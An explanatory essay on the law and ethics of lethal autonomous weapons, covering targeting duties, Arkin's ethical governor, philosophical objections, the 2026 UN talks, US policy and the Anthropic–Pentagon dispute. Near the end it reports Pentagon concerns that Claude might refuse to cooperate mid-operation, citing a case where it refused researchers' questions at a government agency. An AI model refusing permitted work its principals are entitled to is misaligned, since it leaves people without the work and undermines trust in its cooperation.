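In September 2026 a group of government experts at the UN in Geneva agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon. The description, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes in full, covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without its operator intervening. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switches on such a weapon may not know what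 it will hit, or when and where. A drone doesn't qualify if a remote pilot decides on each shot.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The law of war gives an attacker three main duties. Distinction requires attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires doing whatever is feasible to spare civilians.

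#### Distinction

Distinction, or telling military targets from civilian objects, is largely a matter of perception. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from those that are military only because of their use, purpose or location. A civilian bus, for example, is a target only while it carries troops. A sensor can recognise the bus, but somebody has to know what it is currently being used for. The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

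People are harder to classify because their status can depend on what they are doing and what they intend to do. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a shepherd. These are still questions of fact, so better sensing could in principle answer many of them.

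Where a commander uses a weapon can matter as much as its sensor. Suppose a weapon correctly identifies 99 per cent of fighters, mistakes 1 per cent of civilians for fighters, and scans 1,000 people in each of three places.

| Place | Fighters | Civilians | Civilians among those it marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 990 | 10 | 0.01 per cent |
| Contested village | 500 | 500 | 1 per cent |
| City | 10 | 990 | 50 per cent |

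In the city, half the people the weapon would attack are civilians. A weapon that mistook civilians for targets a tenth as often would cut that share to 9 per cent, which is still appalling. Keeping the original weapon at the front line would cut it to nearly zero.

As with the threshold for braking, a person must also decide how certain the weapon has to be that its target is a fighter before it fires. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on these duties, requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it gives no percentage. If someone judges that killing one civilian is as bad as letting 99 fighters go, the weapon should fire only when it is more than 99 per cent certain.

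#### Proportionality

Sensors can't complete the proportionality test, however good they are. Suppose a lorry full of shells is parked outside a house where five civilians are asleep, and bombing it would kill each of them with a probability of 0.8, so the expected civilian death toll is four. The value of destroying the lorry depends on whether the enemy will fire those shells tomorrow, at whom, and what else could stop them. Even if two officers knew all of that, they could disagree about whether four deaths are excessive, because the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify.

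Armies do use numerical thresholds when deciding on strikes that may kill civilians. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes expected to kill about 30 or more civilians. The threshold determined who had to judge whether a strike was proportionate, and a strike expected to kill fewer civilians could still be disproportionate.

#### Precaution

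Precaution falls between the other two. An attacker has to verify the target, choose the weapon and timing that endanger civilians least, warn people where possible, and cancel the attack if civilians turn up. A machine could do much of this well, since it can watch a street for hours and abort in a fraction of a second. But deciding which precautions are "feasible" takes judgment, as does deciding what is "reasonable" in a driver's duty of care. Waiting an hour for the lorry to leave the house would spare the family but might let the shells reach the front.

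### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a system to make a robot comply with these duties. The US Army funded the work, which he described in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The system's central part is the "ethical governor", named after the device that stopped James Watt's steam engines from running too fast.

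The governor sits between the robot's ordinary software and its weapons. When that software proposes an attack, permission to fire is off by default, and the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements about the situation, such as what the target is and what stands near it.
2. It checks these against a set of prohibitions, taken from the law of war and from the army's rules of engagement for the mission. If the attack would violate any of them, the governor withholds permission.
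3. It checks whether at least one obligation to use force applies, such as an order to attack this kind of target in this area. If none does, the robot may not fire, even though nothing forbids it.
4. It searches through the available weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every combination would do more harm than the target's military importance allows, it withholds permission.

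Arkin added three other parts. The first is meant to keep the robot's ordinary behaviour within the rules, so that it proposes fewer unlawful attacks. The second, an "ethical adaptor", compares the damage an attack caused with the estimate made beforehand and adds any excess to a running total that Arkin calls guilt. As the total rises, the robot loses the use of one class of weapon after another. The third, a "responsibility advisor", shows operators what they are authorising and records who overrides the governor, and why.

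In one simulation, Arkin and his colleagues recreated an incident from 2006, when a US drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan. The Americans didn't fire, because their rules restricted attacks on cemeteries. In the simulation, the governor also blocked the attack. But a map is enough to apply that rule. The simulation didn't test the harder task of recognising that the people were Taliban fighters.

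The governor combines methods that motion planners already use. Its prohibitions are hard constraints, and its search for the least harmful attack is an optimisation. It also applies explicit moral rules, but people write those rules and supply the number for military importance. It therefore carries out a proportionality judgment that someone made in advance about a type of target, without having seen the particular target.

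### Could machines break the law less often than soldiers?

Arkin argues that robots, though imperfect, could break the law of war less often than soldiers do, and that if they do, using them would save civilians. A robot needn't shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of its target. It feels no fear or desire for revenge. It also doesn't fit new information to what it already expects, as people do under stress. Arkin cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes.

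His evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About one in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

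This shows that soldiers, like human drivers, set a beatable standard, but it shows much less about whether robots would beat it. Much of what the troops admitted to, such as hitting people or smashing their belongings, happens during searches and patrols, which a drone doesn't do. A drone that replaced some of those soldiers would need to rarely hit the wrong target, and no public record of autonomous weapons compares with Waymo's crash data. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones that can strike independently have already been used in a few conflicts, but not widely. Even then, outsiders often can't tell how much a human was involved in an attack.

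A governor also enforces whatever rules its owner gives it. A robotaxi company with bad safety rules loses customers and gets sued, but a government that wants to terrorise a city could write permissive rules or remove the governor. Soldiers ordered to terrorise a city sometimes refuse. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium on these weapons until they can meet the standard he describes. Many of his critics could also accept that demand for evidence.

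### Sparrow's argument from responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks better performance wouldn't be enough. In "Killer Robots" (2007), he imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime, and we would know to put the pilot on trial.

Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns and chooses for itself will do things they couldn't predict. The commander ordered the mission but not the bombing, and the more autonomous the machine is, the less its choices follow from the orders. The machine itself can't be held responsible, because we couldn't punish it unless we could make it suffer. He compares this to using child soldiers,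 who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' full control but not enough to bear responsibility.

Sparrow applies the responsibility gap argument to autonomous weapons and adds the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for each death, since we owe the enemy at least that much respect. He concludes that using these weapons is unethical, even if they rarely make mistakes.

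Commanders, like designers, can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each case. A commander who releases the weapon knows, or ought to find out, that it sometimes attacks the wrong people. The law already holds commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes that they should have foreseen and failed to prevent. Sparrow's argument is strongest against a machine as independent as a human pilot. With today's weapons, the commander controls where the weapon flies, for how long, and what it may attack.

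The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject the extra premise. In "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016), they compare autonomous weapons to bridges, which engineers build to withstand most floods but not all. If a bridge built to a fair standard falls in an extraordinary flood, people die and nobody is to blame, yet building it was permissible. They think the important question is whether the weapon spreads risk fairly among those it endangers, above all civilians. The Munich planner faces the same question about cyclists and passengers. The analogy is imperfect because people who live beside a river also use the bridge, while civilians in a war zone usually get nothing from the weapon, although they could benefit if the alternative were a less accurate one.

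### Death and dignity

Another objection concerns the people the weapon is allowed to kill. The South African lawyer Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, argued in a 2013 report that machines shouldn't have the power of life and death over human beings. On this view, anyone who takes a person's life ought to recognise its worth. A machine can't do that, so it treats anyone it selects to kill as an object. The objection would hold even if the target were lawful and the machine never hit a civilian.

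Sceptics answer that deaths in war have never been dignified. An artillery shell cannot recognise anyone, and the gunner who fired it may never see the people it kills. Defenders of the argument can say that the gunner at least chose where and when to fire, but somebody also decides to launch an autonomous weapon. That person knows less than the gunner about who will die, though the difference shrinks if the weapon may search only one field for ten minutes. So this version of the argument supports tight limits more clearly than a ban.

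A better version starts from the fact that soldiers sometimes choose not to shoot lawful targets. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, didn't shoot one such target, an enemy soldier running half-dressed along a trench and holding up his trousers, because the man no longer seemed like a fascist to him, only a fellow creature. Arkin's governor would have permitted the shot, since it was not prohibited and was probably obligatory. Replacing soldiers with such machines would remove this kind of mercy from war, along with cruelty. It is hard to know how many lives such mercy saves, and an army that plans to win can't rely on it.

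### Codifying moral judgment and acting for reasons

In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offer two objections to autonomous weapons that are meant to hold however much the engineering improves.

The first argument is that moral judgment can't be codified. Many philosophers think that someone with no moral sense couldn't get the right answer in every case by mechanically applying a list of rules. On their view, there will always be a situation that the rules don't cover, or in which following them is plainly wrong, and it takes judgment to notice. Purves and his colleagues suggest that this judgment may require abilities such as moral imagination, seeing a fact as a moral reason, and adjusting principles and verdicts until they fit together. They argue that a robot can't have these abilities even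 in principle, so it can't replicate moral judgment.

Arkin's defenders can reply that he only asks the robot to obey the law, most of which lawyers have already written down, and to hold its fire otherwise. This works for the cemetery but not for proportionality, where the law itself calls for a judgment. Learned systems raise another difficulty, because a network trained on thousands of officers' verdicts doesn't apply a list of moral rules and might match those verdicts even if nobody can codify them. Purves and his colleagues would say that matching verdicts isn't judging, but that reply moves the argument from what the machine does to what goes on inside it.

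Their second objection is that even if a machine made the same decisions as a good soldier, or better ones, it wouldn't make them for the right reasons. They ask us to consider a soldier who obeys the law of war but fights because he hates the enemy's race, and another who is a sociopath and gives no weight to the fact that an action will kill someone. Most people would be troubled by sending either to war, even if neither ever broke a rule. A machine resembles the sociopath, since the death of its target can't count for it as a reason against firing.

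One objection is that a cruise missile has no reasons for killing either, and this is acceptable because the people who launch it do. Purves and his colleagues answer that an autonomous weapon makes its own decision between the launch and the killing. That answer assumes machines can make moral decisions, which Evans and colleagues dispute. If machines only manipulate symbols and designers do all the moral reasoning, the weapon makes no moral decision, and the only reasons for the killing are the commander's. But those reasons may be thin, because the commander intended to kill anyone who fitted a description and never considered the particular person killed.

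The objection also has limited weight. Purves and his colleagues claim only that a machine's decisions would be deficient in at least one respect, so the decisions could still be better overall. Suppose decent soldiers wrongly killed ten civilians in every thousand attacks and machines wrongly killed five. If an army chose the soldiers for their motives, the five people whom machines would have spared would have a strong complaint.

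### Whether these arguments would forbid driverless cars

Purves and his colleagues consider the objection to their own argument that if machines can't exercise moral judgment or act for the right reasons, it may seem wrong to let them drive. They reply that autonomous weapons are meant to make life-and-death choices, whereas a self-driving car is meant to carry people safely and would face such choices only occasionally.

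The second half of that reply is weak. An automated car rarely has to choose between two certain victims, but its speed and lane position affect who is at risk on nearly every street. If a machine needs moral judgment whenever it distributes risk among people, automated cars need it in routine driving.

The difference in purpose is more convincing, though it supports only one of the two objections. The second objection, which demands that a machine act for the right reasons, comes from the ethics of killing on purpose. A pedestrian can't complain that a car lacks good motives when it brakes for her, and a policy of driving carefully can be justified to her even if a car following it one day hits her. Nobody can justify a weapon to its target in that way. So the second objection could count against weapons without counting against cars.

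The claim that judgment can't be codified doesn't clearly separate weapons from cars. Engineers can answer that a car with written rules and training drives well enough without judgment, and point to its crash record. Arkin would give the same answer for weapons once he had a comparable record. If that answer is good in principle for cars, the case against autonomous weapons has to rest on missing evidence, on proportionality, or on something special about deliberate killing.

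### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The expert group that wrote the description of these weapons finished its work on 5 September 2026, and its report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States weakened other provisions, and the final text dropped a reference to ethics and references to the technical concerns of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The compromise kept the duty to obey existing law.

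Some of the argument was about word order. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, by a participant from a Korean peace group, describes how "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". The United States led the countries that wanted "control" first. Egypt objected that putting control first might let a country claim to comply just by fitting a safety device. The new order stayed, but Ireland and Norway secured a sentence requiring that, however control is exercised, humans judge what measures the law demands and carry them out. These might include limits on where and when a drone can operate. This treats precaution as a human task, even when a machine chooses the target.

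Pakistan, Brazil and others lost a similar dispute over whether the text should refer to "the specific group of targets" or a "group of specific targets". Pakistan's delegate warned that under the first wording, everyone who matched a data profile could count as a specific group, so the definition would not cover weapons that choose among them. OhmyNews gives the example of a profile for people who wear khaki shirts and backpacks and carry something long, which would fit both a soldier and a farmer with a hoe.

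The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, and in October 163 backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes the conference's last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

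The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to draw up an instrument by consensus within two years. The experts may recommend making it binding, so a treaty is still possible, but any member can block one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

The Holy See gave a purely moral reason. Its delegate quoted Pope Leo XIV's view that moral judgment can't be reduced to a machine's calculation, which is close to the first objection of Purves and his colleagues. The UN human rights office doubted that machines could make the complex assessments the law requires, and it was also concerned about accountability. The ICRC gave both moral and practical reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that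 the ICRC contrasted unpredictable autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable, and urged states never to hand life-and-death decisions to machines.

The ICRC also wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people. Its August paper defends the ban mainly on practical grounds: such weapons would probably attack surrendering or wounded soldiers, police might use them where the law allows force only as a last resort, and criminals might acquire them. Perfect sensors could address the concern about surrendering or wounded soldiers but would make the concern about criminals worse.

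### US policy on human judgment

The US and Russia prefer national guidelines to a treaty, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The main American guideline is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials before development and again before use. It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

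The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains that American negotiators rejected fixed thresholds because they could constrain military operations. The negotiators hold that people must keep full responsibility for lethal decisions, but that AI can assist, for example by processing sensor data. Their stated reasoning is partly moral, since it concerns responsibility, and partly military. The directive also requires testing, which adds a concern with reliability.

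The word "appropriate" can be defended because a flexible standard can fit different weapons. A human has no time to approve each shot from a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the gun rarely endangers bystanders, whereas a drone targeting people in a city needs much closer supervision. But the standard also lets the army that wants the weapon decide how much judgment is enough, and outsiders have no number or rule to check that decision against.

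### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Defense Department, now the Department of War, and the AI company Anthropic entered a legal dispute over who decides. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, which allowed the government to keep its products out of military contracts.

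Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the company excluded fully autonomous weapons because current models weren't reliable enough to power them, which would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and didn't call them wrong in principle. By contrast, he objected to mass surveillance at home on the grounds that it is incompatible with democratic values.

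The Pentagon also cited reliability, but its concern was that a model might not follow instructions, while Anthropic's was that a model might kill the wrong people. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use.

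Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but couldn't punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain risk designation, under a law that doesn't require the supplier to have hostile intentions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of the model after delivery, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling. The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

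Neither court had to decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill. But the Pentagon's fear bears on Arkin's proposal, because an ethical governor would also sometimes stop a robot from firing during an operation. His design lets an operator override the governor and records who did so. An army that won't let software block its fire could use the override routinely, and the governor would then protect civilians no better than the operator overriding it.
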